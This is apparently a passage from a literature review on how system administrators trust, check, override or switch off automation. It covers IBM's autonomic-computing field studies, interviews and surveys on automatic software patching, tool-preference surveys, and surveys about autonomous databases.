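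The choice of sites depended largely on which organisations would give IBM access. Kandogan and colleagues found it much easier to get permission to film inside their own company, and "extremely challenging" to obtain the legal agreements elsewhere. Haber and Kandogan report in *Security Administration in the Wild* that some commercial and government organisations refused. All the sites were large, so the studies describe specialists working in teams rather than lone administrators in small businesses.

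IBM was also studying its own market, since it sold administrators their tools and was promoting autonomic computing as the answer to their difficulties. This doesn't seem to have stopped the researchers from criticising vendors. They describe, for instance, an administrator who lost 45 minutes because two tools from the same vendor displayed one setting so differently that he thought it was two settings. IBM's commercial interest is easier to see in the researchers' question, which was how to design autonomic systems that would suit administrators. It left aside whether administrators wanted such systems at all.

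Being watched may have changed how people behaved. Haber and Kandogan believed that administrators got used to the camera within a few hours, but admitted this was hard to prove. In one case, an observer created work for a security administrator. During a meeting at a university, the observer looked up a hacking tool on the web out of curiosity, and within minutes the administrator, who was elsewhere, had spotted the traffic, identified the laptop and asked colleagues whose it was.

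The most serious limit for this subject is time. Administrators often told the researchers that they should have come last week. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a self-managing feature surprises each administrator once in a working year of 240 days. The chance of seeing at least one surprise in 25 days of watching is

1 − (239/240)²⁵ ≈ 10%.

Observers would need about 720 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a rare automation surprise. The field studies are therefore good evidence of daily habits, such as rehearsing and checking by command, but they would be weak evidence of how administrators react to these surprises even if every site had used many self-managing features.

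### Automation that reports and people who decide

The group watched some people use automation, mostly tools that gathered information. At a large public university, the security administrators ran software that scanned network traffic and emailed them about anything suspicious. Aaron, a junior team member, checked for these alerts five to ten times an hour, and most were false alarms.

One afternoon, an alert reported that a previously hacked machine had sent a file to another machine on the network. Aaron searched the traffic log for the file's name and recognised it as a set of performance tests. He looked up the machine's owner in a database and then on the web, and found that the owner worked on parallel computing. Finally, he opened the machine's web page and found that it belonged to a research group that measured computer performance, which meant the transfer was legitimate.

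Aaron kept using the tool despite its frequent false alarms, which are a cause of disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's theory. He had even adapted it by adding notes about which machines had been attacked and when. He probably tolerated the false alarms because each took only a few minutes of his time, while a missed attack could do the university far more harm. He could also decide for himself how to respond to each alert. If the same software had blocked every suspicious transfer, each false alarm would have interrupted somebody's research, and the team might have been less willing to use it.

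Automatic protection could also have spoiled some of the administrators' best work. During an international series of break-ins, they sometimes left a compromised machine running so that they could trace the attackers through it. Aaron's senior colleague Joe was frustrated when another institution switched off a machine he had been using for this. A self-protecting system that shut intruders out at once, as IBM promised, would have worked against Joe. He would have had to override it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, and a count of overrides would not record those reasons.

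*Policy-based IT Automation* (Kandogan, Bailey and colleagues, 2008) describes the clearest case of someone rejecting what an automated tool supplied. Ryan, who planned how to divide storage equipment among customers, had a database that the storage devices filled in automatically. A customer sent him a spreadsheet request for a server named QB02QDS061. Ryan could not find that name in the database, so he searched by the hardware's identification number and found the same hardware listed as QB02QAS061.

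Ryan went with the customer's spreadsheet. He knew that the database sometimes recorded the name of a network zone in place of a server's name, and since the customer had given the right hardware number, the customer's server name was probably right too. If necessary, he could check on the storage device itself. He distrusted one field of the database, for a reason he could state, and kept relying on the rest. This fits Lee and See's finding that people can work around a predictable fault. It also shows why it is hard to classify people as users or non-users of a tool.

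Ryan's policy was to give each customer the performance and reliability they would have if they owned all the equipment, but nobody had specified how much performance was enough, and no database could supply the answer. Kandogan and colleagues argue that organisations often leave policies vague on purpose and depend on people to interpret them. In his 2010 talk, Haber gave this as his main reason for doubting that fully autonomic systems would come soon. He argued that businesses express their goals in human language, so a system would have to understand language to pursue them. He also remarked that after nine years IBM was not selling any "autonomic systems", though it had automated many parts of its products. The memory tuner in DB2 was one of those parts.

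None of the tools that Aaron and Ryan used changed a live system on its own. How they handled doubtful information is evidence about reliance on tools, but it does not establish how they would have responded if a tool had taken doubtful actions.

### "If it doesn't work once, it's out"

In a smaller study, *Work Practices of System Administrators* (2008), Velasquez and Weisband asked administrators directly why they used some tools and avoided others. They shadowed a senior administrator, whom they call Steve, for two days and interviewed six others. The six averaged 14 years as administrators. Three worked at a large computing services company and three at a university. The researchers took handwritten notes because security and privacy concerns ruled out recordings. Velasquez worked at another IBM laboratory by the time the paper appeared, so the study is not an entirely independent check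 on the Almaden studies.

One of the administrators said of his tools, "if it doesn't work once, it's out", and he would find another for that task. This sounds like the extreme form of the feedback loop that Lee and See describe, since he would never learn whether the failure had been a fluke. It may also be sensible, because an administrator loses very little by dropping one tool when several can do the job. A self-managing feature built into a database has no such substitute, so the alternative is to do the work by hand or write a script.

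The remark is one person's description of his own rule, and nobody watched him apply it. Others were more forgiving, and put up with known faults in a tool that gave them something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. One administrator's favourite graphical tool was slow to start and froze during complex tasks, and he coped by hardly ever closing it. Another ran five commands because his graphical tool left out some figures he wanted, then switched to that tool for a better overall picture.

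Velasquez and Weisband also found that administrators habitually used commands to check their systems. One completed a task in a graphical tool and then confirmed the result on the command line, in case the screen was showing stored information. Some had discovered that tools were displaying wrong figures for data flow, but only after noticing discrepancies and investigating at length. Steve ran a command after each attempted repair to check the system's state.

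Yet the same interviewees relied on automatic monitors so that they could concentrate on one task with some reassurance that "the rest of the system is being watched". Although the monitors only sent messages, they depended on them to notice problems. This exposes them to the danger that Haubert saw in silent backups, because a lack of messages may mean that the monitor has failed.

When Velasquez and Weisband asked why people preferred certain tools, many answered that they had used them for a long time, or that they or a respected colleague had written them. These answers correspond fairly well to Lee and See's sources of trust. People who have used a tool for a long time know how it performs, those who wrote it know how it works, and those who know its author have some idea of what it is for. When a large vendor releases a new self-managing feature, administrators have none of these reasons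 to trust it.

The paper ends with a list of 14 qualities that seem to matter to administrators, including accuracy, speed, reliability and the ability to run a tool from a script. The researchers drew the list partly from a review of 29 earlier studies, including IBM's, so its agreement with the Almaden findings is weaker evidence than it looks. They proposed that these qualities affect administrators' satisfaction with a tool, which in turn affects their use of it. Velasquez later tested this in a survey of 125 administrators.

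### Advice for systems that did not yet exist

Barrett and colleagues used their observations to advise designers of autonomic systems. They worried that such systems would add a new kind of error. People already mistype commands or skip steps with ordinary tools, but when a system follows general goals, it can also interpret a goal differently from how the person meant it. George's "internal port" is a small example, because the software accepted a value that meant something different from what he intended. An autonomic system might spread such a mismatch across many components before anyone noticed.

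| What the researchers saw | What they recommended for autonomic systems |
|---|---|
| Administrators rehearsed changes on copies of the live system | Test copies that are easy to build and keep up to date, and ways to test goals as well as commands |
| Recovering from a failed script took over an hour | Quick undo, and a warning before any step that has none |
| Administrators moved rapidly between tools to find a fault, and no tool showed the whole system | A simple picture in normal times, and any amount of detail on demand when something goes wrong |
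| Administrators juggled long tasks and often had to break off | Several views open at once, with enough context to keep them apart |

The third recommendation tries to avoid Bainbridge's problem of the operator who has to take over without having followed what the system was doing. Barrett and colleagues accepted that administrators would not watch an autonomic system closely, since it was meant to relieve them of that work, so they wanted administrators to be able to catch up quickly. Watching people use ordinary tools could not show whether an administrator can do so in the middle of an emergency.

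The table omits the advice that matters most for trust because it did not come from fieldwork. Barrett and colleagues suggested that a system should begin by making recommendations and should act automatically once administrators had become comfortable applying them. They took the idea from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of degrees of automation. Kephart and Chess had made much the same proposal, as had Ganek and Corbi. None of these three IBM teams had observed an administrator making the transition from recommendations to automatic action.

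Two WebSphere features that IBM already called autonomic, the Performance Advisor and the Log and Trace Analyzer, might have provided a test. Barrett and colleagues explain what these tools were built to do but do not describe anyone using them. It would have been useful to know how often administrators took the Performance Advisor's suggestions and what they checked first. The closest observation is about management consoles in general. Administrators rarely watched them and mostly reacted after something had failed.

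By 2007, Haber and Bailey had a much longer list of guidelines for administration tools of every kind, several of which would suit self-managing features particularly well. They wanted tools to record every setting that changed, who had started an operation and why, because troubleshooters usually check that a system is alive and then find out what has changed. They wanted people to be able to pause, undo and resume long operations. They also proposed scripts in which some steps run automatically and others wait for a person. They had not tested the guidelines and acknowledged that some might conflict.

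The Almaden group had seen administrators struggle to share what was on their screens, and Haber and Bailey concluded that administration tools should have collaboration built in. That seems a natural conclusion from George's case, but when Velasquez and Weisband asked about it a year later, the administrators they studied preferred to keep collaboration in separate tools. One complained that built-in features "slow down [his] already slow app", and Steve, tired of maintaining contact details in several programs, wanted only one messaging tool.

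## Interviews about automatic updates and other automation that can be switched off

Software updates offer more direct evidence of refusal than the IBM field studies could, because software can update itself and most administrators have had the chance to let it. An update, or patch, changes installed software to close a security hole, fix a fault or add a feature. When automatic updating is on, a machine downloads the patch, installs it and restarts if necessary, so an administrator who switches automatic updating off has refused a self-managing feature.

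Li, Rogers and colleagues (2019), in *Keepers of the Machines*, surveyed 102 administrators in the United States and interviewed 17, for one to three hours each. Tiefenau, Häring and colleagues (2020), in *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources*, interviewed seven administrators at companies with offices in Germany, then surveyed 67 people, most of them in Europe. Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues (2020), in *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?*, read 356 emails that opened discussions on PatchManagement.org, a mailing list for administrators, between March and July 2018, and did no interviews. *Not as easy as just update* (2024) reports a larger survey from 2021, in which 220 administrators answered many of the same questions.

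These samples overlap. All but one of Li's interviewees had also taken the survey. All three surveys drew some of their respondents from Reddit, and the 2021 survey was also sent to the mailing list that Jenkins and colleagues had studied.

### The settings on offer

Windows 98 notified users about critical patches but left them to download and install the patches themselves. A later version of Windows XP did both by default, though users could opt out. According to Jenkins and colleagues, Microsoft saw patching rates on Windows XP rise from 5% to 90% as a result. The theories of reliance predict such an increase when a feature is on by default. However, these rates are for Windows XP users in general, not administrators specifically.

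From about 2003, organisations could instead run a local update server, on which an administrator chose the patches to offer. The organisation's computers then installed those patches automatically. A 2005 successor also let the administrator release a patch to some machines before others. The software works in recommend-only mode when patches are chosen but automates their installation, so one decision can change a thousand machines.

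That arrangement makes survey answers about "automation" hard to interpret. In the 2021 survey, 60% of administrators called their patching "mostly automated", about 16% "fully automated" and 5% "fully manual". Someone who studies and approves every patch could truthfully choose "mostly automated". Li and colleagues asked about automatic updates separately, which gives a more useful count. Of their 102 respondents, 44 had enabled automatic updates for at least some software, 64 used update-management tools, 50 used their own scripts, and 40 still installed some updates by hand. Most used more than one method, so few were simply for or against automatic updating.

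### One patch, from Tuesday to production

Microsoft releases its regular patches on the second Tuesday of each month, all within an hour. Three quarters of the administrators in the 2021 survey said they usually or always knew of a new patch because they were expecting it. Finding out what a patch will do takes longer. Respondents to Li's survey used a median of five kinds of source, including security advisories, vendors' notices, mailing lists and forums. Markus, one of the German interviewees (the names are pseudonyms), said he had to trust that the vendor had classified a patch correctly.

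The administrator then decides whether to install the update. Nearly all of Li's respondents (97) regularly installed security updates, but only 63 regularly installed other kinds. One interviewee avoided feature updates because "new features mean new problems". Vendors often bundle the two, which makes that policy hard to follow. With Windows 10, Microsoft also replaced separate patches for each issue with large monthly packages. If one fix in a package causes trouble, the administrator has to block the whole package, including the fixes she wants.

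Many administrators now wait before installing a patch and ask their peers about it. One member of the mailing list, who generally waited "a day or so", had read a new patch's known problems and asked whether it was really necessary. The member compared it to a medicine that cures one thing and makes the patient suicidal. Another asked exactly which network card had failed for those who lost their connections after the May updates. A vendor's notice seldom includes such details on the first day, because the vendor may not know them either. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) follows two Microsoft patches that had no known issues when they were released. Users then reported problems, and Microsoft issued several corrections and changed its official guidance.

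Of Li's respondents, 83 tested updates in some way. The most common method, used by 43 of them, was to install the patch on a few machines, wait for problems, and then move on to more. One respondent let patches "bake" on unimportant machines for over a month. An interviewee gave them to volunteers for a week, since volunteers were good at reporting faults. Another picked machines that were active but not the busiest, reasoning that an unused machine is a poor place to test. On the mailing list, one administrator had patched a test environment overnight and found that six servers had failed, and another had tried a new version of Windows on two home computers.

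The test copies that the IBM group saw at large data centres are less common elsewhere. About a third of Li's respondents mentioned dedicated test machines or a testing team. In the 2021 survey, 36% of respondents had a dedicated test environment, as did 46% of those who answered about servers. The overall figure is close to Li's, although *Not as easy as just update* presents it as lower than earlier research had suggested. Li's question was open-ended, so some people with test machines may not have thought to mention them.

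The last step is to install the patch on production systems. Of Li's 17 interviewees, 12 did this outside working hours, and 13 kept to a predictable schedule so that users would know when to expect an interruption. Tiefenau and colleagues asked how long an update took to reach every machine after its release. Thirty respondents said a week or less, and nine said more than a month.

In Li's survey, 56 respondents had learned of a faulty update from user complaints and only 21 from monitoring the updated machines. In response, 48 uninstalled the update, 35 restored an earlier copy of the system, and 15 kept the update and looked for a workaround. Li and colleagues concluded that administrators put a working system ahead of a secure one.

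In the later survey, only 22% said they would immediately uninstall a patch that caused an error, while 77% would investigate. This can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' results, because they asked how people handled such problems, while respondents to the later survey were given a list of actions to take on detecting one. Someone who investigates first and uninstalls the patch later would fit both results.

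### Allowing updates and refusing them

Administrators who let updates install automatically mostly said they had too many machines to do otherwise. One of Li's respondents said a small team could not manage so many machines without automation, and another called it essential for more than ten machines. A few were relaxed about the risk that an update would break something. One admitted that installing Microsoft's updates without testing was "a poor habit" but had never had a problem with them. Another skipped testing because security patches were compulsory anyway and any breakage would be "fixed downstream".

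The bluntest refusal came from an interviewee who had found that applying updates, even manually, caused more trouble than leaving them out: "Production machines, they don't get updates". This policy leaves known security holes open. Other administrators object only to the automatic timing, so they switch off automatic updating and install every security patch on Saturday night.

Lee and See's feedback loop is easier to escape with patches than with a memory tuner. Thousands of organisations install the same patch and many discuss it in public, so an administrator who has stopped updating can still find out how well updates are working. But other organisations' experience is an imperfect guide to her own systems. Server administrators were less likely than administrators of desktop and laptop computers to use online advice when deciding which patches to install first. *Not as easy as just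 update* suggests this may be because each organisation sets up its servers differently.

Much of the apparent distrust in these interviews is about interruption or extra work. In Tiefenau's survey, 61 of the 67 respondents said they had at some time held back an update because of worries about stability, and 59 because of worries about downtime. One of Li's interviewees had spent three months getting automated updating to work properly. Milan and Markus, in Germany, said that extending their update tools to cover other vendors' software took extra work, which they didn't always do when few machines would benefit. Brown and Hellerstein had reached the same conclusion about installation packages at IBM.

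Alexander, another of the German interviewees, gives the clearest example of a changed habit. His organisation's servers had run Solaris 10, an operating system that needed considerable downtime for each update, and he updated them three times a year. After moving to Solaris 11, which needs almost no downtime and makes it easy to go back to the previous version, he updated them once a week. This is consistent with administrators accepting changes more readily when they can reverse them, but downtime fell at the same time and the account is one man's recollection, so it cannot show which difference mattered.

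### Managers, vendors and the final say

In the 2021 survey, 81% of administrators said they or their team made the final decision about a patch. One of Li's interviewees could update 1,800 machines without answering to anybody, and accepted that a mistake might lose the company a lot of money.

Other administrators needed permission to install updates. One respondent expected to be fired for installing them without first convincing management, and another had to fight for Windows updates because managers considered them untrustworthy. A third said updating was slow because the business wouldn't approve the work, and would otherwise have installed updates as soon as they had been tested. The interviewee whose production machines got no updates also attributed that policy partly to the business. In these accounts, managers were more cautious than administrators, although the people on call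 should be the more cautious ones if they are blamed when something breaks. Updates may be an exception because an administrator who leaves a security hole open may also be blamed for a break-in. Nobody interviewed the managers, so only the administrators' side of these disagreements is known.

Policy can also require administrators to patch quickly. One respondent had to install patches within 5, 10 or 30 days, depending on their severity. Lorenz, who worked at a smaller German company, felt a more personal pressure. He said "you look like an idiot" when you bring down a git server, which holds the programmers' code, and that this haunted him.

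Vendors sometimes override administrators' settings. In 2018, members of the mailing list reported that Windows 10 computers had moved to a new version although they were set to defer it. One member, from a small or medium-sized business, had followed Microsoft's latest instructions for deferring updates and was running a version that Microsoft still supported, but complained that "they update you anyway". In its documentation, Microsoft justified the change as protection against the latest security threats.

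In this case, Microsoft had bypassed the administrator's override of automatic updates. Lee and See would call this a failure of purpose, since the updater worked as Microsoft intended and the administrator objected to that intention. It also makes administrators less sure that they can turn automatic updating off, which is what makes it tolerable. Another member asked how Microsoft would "gain back the trust". Jenkins and colleagues found the messages about Microsoft's conduct overwhelmingly negative, but there were only 12 of them. Security software can also update outside an administrator's schedule, as CrowdStrike's did with a faulty update in 2024.

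### How often patches go wrong

Of the 98 people who told Li and colleagues how often they met a problematic update, 96 had met at least one. That sounds damning, but administrators install updates for years. The median respondent had 11 years of experience, or about 132 monthly rounds of patching. If each round had a 3% chance of bringing a bad update, the chance of meeting at least one in that time would be

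1 − 0.97¹³² ≈ 98%.

Almost everyone would have a story to tell, even if 97 rounds out of 100 passed quietly.

Fifty-four respondents said bad updates were infrequent, 36 said they came every few rounds, and 6 said they came in most rounds. Tiefenau's respondents were similarly divided, with 55% agreeing and 37% disagreeing that problems after installation were only a minor concern because they seldom happened. Those who tested updates first did not differ significantly from those who didn't, but one group had 45 people and the other had 22, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

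All of these answers depend on memory. Administrators are more likely to remember a patch that took down the email system than the many that caused no trouble, so interviews probably overstate how often updates fail and understate how much administrators rely on them without thinking. People also misremember their own routines, as George's work diary showed. Li and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't mention a practice when answering an open question may still follow it. The people who take part may also not be representative. Only about half of those who started Tiefenau's survey finished it, and Li and colleagues suspected that well-paid administrators who gave up their time for a small reward were unusually committed.

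The mailing list avoids some of the problems with memory because people wrote while they were dealing with the fault. But it has a stronger bias, toward failures, because people rarely start a discussion to announce that a patch worked. Of the 356 opening emails, 145 were about errors and troubleshooting, and 16 were about new attacks and vulnerabilities. These counts don't measure how much administrators worry about breakage compared with attackers, because the list's rules forbid announcing a vulnerability without also offering a way to reduce the danger, which must have lowered the second number.

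### The price of waiting

When a vendor releases a patch, attackers compare the new software with the old to find the vulnerability, then write an attack for machines that don't yet have the patch. The day after Microsoft's monthly patch release is nicknamed "Exploit Wednesday". *Not as easy as just update* cites research in which attacks on a vulnerability increased about 100,000-fold after it became public.

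Delaying an update and installing a faulty one have both led to well-known failures. The WannaCry malware took several British hospital trusts offline in 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch that would have protected them. In January 2018, Microsoft hurried out patches for Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, and withdrew some the following week because they left computers unable to start. A Windows 10 update later that year deleted people's documents.

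Waiting therefore has a price that can be compared with what it saves. Suppose a patch has a chance *q* of breaking something on the administrator's system, which would cost her *B* hours. Suppose also that in each week after release, other people's reports lead to the repair of half the remaining faults. Meanwhile, there is a chance *h* each week that someone attacks her through the open hole, at a cost of *A* hours. Waiting the first week pays if

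½ × *q* × *B* > *h* × *A*.

In this example, *q* is 8.6%, the average failure rate that 50 administrators estimated in a 2007 survey by Crameri and colleagues, which Jenkins and colleagues cite. The other numbers are invented. If a broken patch takes 20 hours to deal with, the first week of waiting saves 0.86 hours on average. If a successful attack takes 2,000 hours to deal with, waiting that week is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack is below about 1 in 2,300. The second week saves half as much, so the limit falls to about 1 in 4,700, while attackers are getting better at exploiting the vulnerability.

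It can therefore be sensible to delay a patch briefly, even if a long delay for the same patch on the same machine would be reckless. Published advice also favours a limited delay. Beattie and colleagues calculated in 2002 that the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after release, and the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme allows two weeks. The 2002 figures are much too old to follow now because they depend on how quickly attackers worked at the time.

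The comparison also shows a weakness in updating machines in stages. Administrators usually leave until last the machines whose failure would do the most damage. Li and colleagues point out that these production machines often deal directly with the outside world, where attackers can reach them. Ordering machines by *B* alone therefore leaves some of those with the highest *h* unprotected for longest. An administrator might do better to test briefly and then patch the exposed servers before the office computers, even though a server failure would be more embarrassing.

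Delaying an update works only because other people install it sooner and find its faults. Much of this evidence comes from administrators who leave automatic updating on and volunteers who accept patches early. If every organisation waited a week, nobody would have found the faults by the end of it, and attackers would have gained seven days. Delaying is still reasonable for each cautious administrator, but advice to delay becomes less useful as more people follow it.

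### An assistant for IT architects

Wolf and Blomberg (2019), in *Intelligent Systems in Everyday Work Practices*, studied IT architects who were getting an "intelligent" tool while its developers were still designing it. The architects' job was to read long requests from clients and design technical services to meet them, and the tool was meant to help. The study is only indirect evidence about administrators, because the architects planned systems instead of operating them and the tool made no changes to running systems.

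The architects were curious about how the intelligent features worked, and they found some problems in using the tool. They also asked how it would fit with the other processes and workflows in their design work, a question that better accuracy would not answer. An administrator could ask the same about an updater that had never installed a faulty patch but restarted the payroll server on the last working day of the month.

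## Surveys of administrators' trust in their tools

The patching surveys mostly covered what administrators did with updates. Other surveys have covered administrators' opinions of their tools and, more recently, whether they would let AI change a running system on its own. The older opinion surveys concern tools that act only on command, so applying their findings to self-managing features requires inference.

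### How much administrators think they understand

In May 2000, ten months before Horn's speech on autonomic computing, Hrebec and Stiber of the University of Washington posted eight questions to 12 internet newsgroups, and 54 administrators replied. *A Survey of System Administrator Mental Models and Situation Awareness* (Hrebec and Stiber, 2001) reports that the administrators rated their understanding of their own system as 77% complete on average. They credited 49% of what they knew to hands-on experience, 25% to their own reading, 12% to colleagues, and 13% to formal training and education.

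When administrators in Hrebec and Stiber's survey met a problem they didn't know how to solve, they looked online 43% of the time, experimented 37%, contacted the manufacturer 16% and used the manufacturer's diagnostic tools 10%. These figures overlap because one problem can lead to several actions. The limited use of manufacturers' help may reflect a distrust that would make self-healing products harder to sell. Hrebec and Stiber point out that the help may instead have been too slow or expensive, or that administrators may have welcomed a new problem as a chance to learn.

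Respondents who felt they knew their systems well also tended to credit more of that knowledge to hands-on work, with a modest correlation of 0.35. If administrators learn through hands-on work, a feature that takes over that work also removes their chance to learn from it, as Bainbridge feared. However, the correlation may only show that confident people are more inclined to believe they taught themselves.

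The 77% figure needs similar caution, because people can't easily count things they have never heard of. George, the web administrator with the blocked port, for example, spent two and a half hours fixing his ports and thought he understood them for most of that time.

Only 20 of 50 respondents thought that the managers who controlled their resources understood what system administration involved, although 36 said they got the resources they needed. An employer who doesn't understand the job will find it hard to judge whether an administrator was careless to leave a self-managing feature on.

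### IBM's survey of command lines and graphical tools

IBM's Almaden group followed its field studies with a survey of 101 administrators, whom it found through newsgroups and professional organisations. It asked them to compare the command-line and graphical tools they used for administration. Haber and Bailey give the results:

| Quality | Command line better | Graphical tools better |
|---|---|---|
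| Speed | 89% | 5% |
| Reliability | 82% | 5% |
| Trustworthiness | 81% | 4% |
| Robustness | 81% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 11% |
| Likeability | 56% | 31% |
| Ease of use | 39% | 47% |

Three publications draw on the same respondents, so this survey is easy to count more than once. Takayama and Kandogan (2006) give the detailed account in *Trust as an underlying factor of system administrator interface choice*. Haber and Bailey published the percentages a year later. Kandogan and colleagues describe a single survey of "about 100" administrators and refer readers to the 2006 paper for the details.

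Administrators' trust in a tool did not always match how easy they found it or whether they mainly used it. In the table, 81% found the command line more trustworthy and 47% found graphical tools easier to use, so at least 28% must have said both. *System Administrators Prefer Command Line Interfaces, Don't They?* (Voronkov, Martucci and Lindskog, 2019) reports that 65% of Takayama and Kandogan's participants mainly used the command line, so at least roughly one in six trusted it more but did not mainly use it.

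IBM also adapted a questionnaire that measures trust between colleagues. It distinguishes trust based on reasons, such as a good record, from trust based on feelings. Kandogan and colleagues concluded that reasons played the major role. Many people who trusted the command line more did not like it more, which supports this conclusion. But one respondent commented, "Please NO MORE GUI!", and added that people who need a graphical interface aren't qualified for their jobs. That respondent saw using the command line partly as a sign of competence, so a rating of trustworthiness may include some pride.

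### What makes a tool seem good

Velasquez and Weisband had listed qualities that administrators seemed to want in their tools. For *Designing Tools for System Administrators* (2008), Velasquez, Weisband and Durcikova surveyed 125 administrators to test which of those qualities were associated with a favourable view of a tool. They advertised on the message boards of professional associations and invited people to pass the survey on. Respondents had worked as administrators for 12 years on average. Each chose the tool they used most and rated it on 64 statements.

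The researchers adapted a model of how computer users form opinions. It has four stages:

1. The user judges the quality of the information a tool gives and the quality of the tool itself.
2. Those judgements affect how satisfied the user is with each.
3. Satisfaction affects how useful and how easy to use the tool seems.
4. Usefulness and ease of use shape the user's attitude towards using it.

A path coefficient measures the strength of each link in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. For example, the coefficient from accuracy to information quality was 0.58. If two respondents gave the same ratings for everything else in that part of the model, but one rated accuracy one standard deviation higher, the model would predict that person's rating of information quality to be 0.58 standard deviations higher.

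Only four qualities had a statistically significant link to the first stage. The last column below comes from multiplying the published coefficients along every route from a quality to the final attitude and adding the products.

| Quality | What it affects | Path coefficient | Overall link to attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Information quality | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Verification (information about the results of earlier actions) | Information quality | 0.22 | 0.03 |
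| Reliability | System quality | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Credibility | System quality | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Accuracy has the largest coefficient, but credibility's overall link to attitude is nearly twice as strong. Credibility is part of the quality of the tool itself, which strongly predicts satisfaction with the tool (0.81). That satisfaction strongly predicts ease of use (0.66), which has a slightly stronger link to attitude (0.50) than usefulness does (0.40). Accuracy is part of information quality, which reaches attitude only through usefulness, and each link on that route is weaker.

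Together, accuracy and verification accounted for 55% of the variation in ratings of information quality, and reliability and credibility for 75% of the variation in ratings of system quality. These percentages are high for a survey, but people who like a tool may well rate it highly on everything, which would inflate the figures. The directions of cause and effect in the model are also assumptions. Respondents answered all the questions at one sitting, so the data can't establish whether finding a tool credible leads people to rate its quality highly or the reverse.

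Speed, flexibility and situation awareness did not have significant links, but designers would be wrong to conclude that administrators don't care about them. Respondents rated the importance of situation awareness 3.72 on average, with answers ranging from 1 to 5. Because everyone rated the tool they used most, the survey also left out tools they had rejected. If administrators quickly abandon slow tools, nearly all the tools in the survey will be fast enough, and differences in speed will predict very little.

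The same choice means the survey can't explain why administrators refuse to use a tool. Velasquez and colleagues did not test whether respondents intended to use a tool, since they were already using it. The earlier interview study, *Work Practices of System Administrators*, quoted an administrator who dropped any tool that failed once, so in this survey he would have rated one that hadn't failed yet.

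*Trust and distrust in information systems at the workplace* reports a study of other occupations that also covered distrust. Researchers collected 111 incidents from 30 professionals who had strongly trusted or distrusted a computer system at work, then surveyed 179 professionals. Reliability and credibility were the most important predictors of both trust and distrust. Credibility there referred to the information a system supplies, whereas Velasquez and colleagues treated it as a property of the tool, so the two studies agree less closely than the shared word suggests.

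### Firewall administrators who prefer windows

By 2018, most of the evidence that administrators prefer the command line came from studies more than ten years old. Voronkov and colleagues surveyed 300 administrators who had worked with firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. For firewall work, 60% preferred a graphical interface and 32% preferred the command line, while 70% mainly used a graphical interface and 24% mainly used the command line.

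This contradicts IBM's result less directly than it seems to, because IBM asked which kind of tool was more trustworthy, while Voronkov and colleagues asked which one people preferred. Even in IBM's survey, graphical tools were rated easier to use, and ease of use matters more in a job that someone does only occasionally. About 74% of the firewall administrators spent four hours a week or less on firewalls. One said that a graphical tool saved having to remember the commands.

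Their comments also include many of the old complaints about trust. In 22 comments, respondents described graphical tools as unreliable, and one said you sometimes cannot tell whether the tool is processing a change or has locked up. Another 30 comments were about losing sight of what the firewall was doing. But in 124 comments, respondents praised the clearer view of the configuration that graphical tools give, and in eight they described the command line as prone to error. Many administrators apparently accept some doubt about a graphical tool because they can see all their rules in it.

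Of the 20 people with basic knowledge of firewalls, 70% preferred graphical tools, compared with 54% of the 52 experts. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that experts trust graphical tools less. More of the experts preferred graphical tools than preferred the command line.

Voronkov and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that graphical tools have improved and that many of their respondents were generalists. They also considered an influx of inexperienced administrators, but 83% of respondents had more than three years' experience.

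### Trusting a command and trusting a decision

Administrators trust the command line because it does what they typed, when they typed it, and reports the result. If the command was a bad idea, the mistake is theirs. A self-managing feature also decides what to do and when, so trusting it means trusting its decisions. An administrator can fully trust the command that reports the state of DB2's memory tuner and still think the tuner is moving memory to the wrong place, or trust the tuner and disbelieve the graphical console that displays its status. IBM's 81% therefore does not indicate how many administrators would leave the tuner on.

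Administrators who like the command line may also like automation. In 64 comments, the firewall administrators named automation as a strength of the command line, and lack of automation was among their main complaints about graphical tools. They meant automation through scripts, in which the administrator still chooses every action.

Some of the findings, such as those on verification, probably carry over to self-managing tools, because a person who didn't choose an action has even more need to know how it turned out. Velasquez and colleagues remark that a tool can list past actions more easily than their outcomes. If a self-managing feature logged only "moved memory to sorting area", the administrator would have to work out whether the move had helped. This is still an inference from tools that people operate by hand.

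### Automation and the database administrator's job

Administrators may resist self-managing tools because they fear losing work, and database administrators have had good reason to think about that risk since Oracle began selling an "autonomous" database. In 2019, Unisphere Research asked 217 database managers and administrators in a user group for Oracle's customers about this fear. It conducted the survey in partnership with Oracle, which had an interest in the answers.

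Murphy (2019), writing on Oracle's own blog, reports that when respondents had to choose between two predictions, 60% expected database automation to enhance or elevate the administrator's job and 40% expected it to eliminate jobs. The trade publication DBTA covered the same survey in *Self-Driving Databases Are Ready to Hit the Road*, but reported only the 60% and told readers that database administrators "don't fear" the increased use of automation.

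Respondents had to choose between two answers, so they couldn't say that automation would leave fewer but better jobs. An administrator who expected that might still resist automation if she doubted that she would get one of the remaining jobs. The 40% also covers people who expected other administrators to lose their jobs but weren't worried about their own. The published results don't connect either answer with what respondents did about automation at work, so the survey is evidence that many administrators expected job losses, but not that this expectation led them to switch off any automation.

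Of the respondents, 69% thought automation would make their job more focused on the business, but only 22% expected a significant change. Overwork or scheduling was named by 66% as the biggest challenge in setting up databases.

Respondents' confidence in autonomous databases depended on the task. DBTA reports that 68% considered the databases ready for basic tasks, and 59% expected human oversight to increase as their organisations introduced them. While 55% expected automation to reduce errors and bottlenecks, only 36% expected it to reduce downtime. The last figure is notable because a vendor helped to run the survey, and vendors sell self-healing largely as a cure for downtime.

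### Engineers who want people "on the loop"

*Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) surveyed practitioners about self-adaptation, meaning software that adjusts itself through a feedback loop, as the memory tuner does. The academic researchers invited 355 people from their own professional networks and received 184 valid responses from 21 countries. They sought architects, developers and testers as well as operators, so many respondents probably build such systems and are not on call for them.

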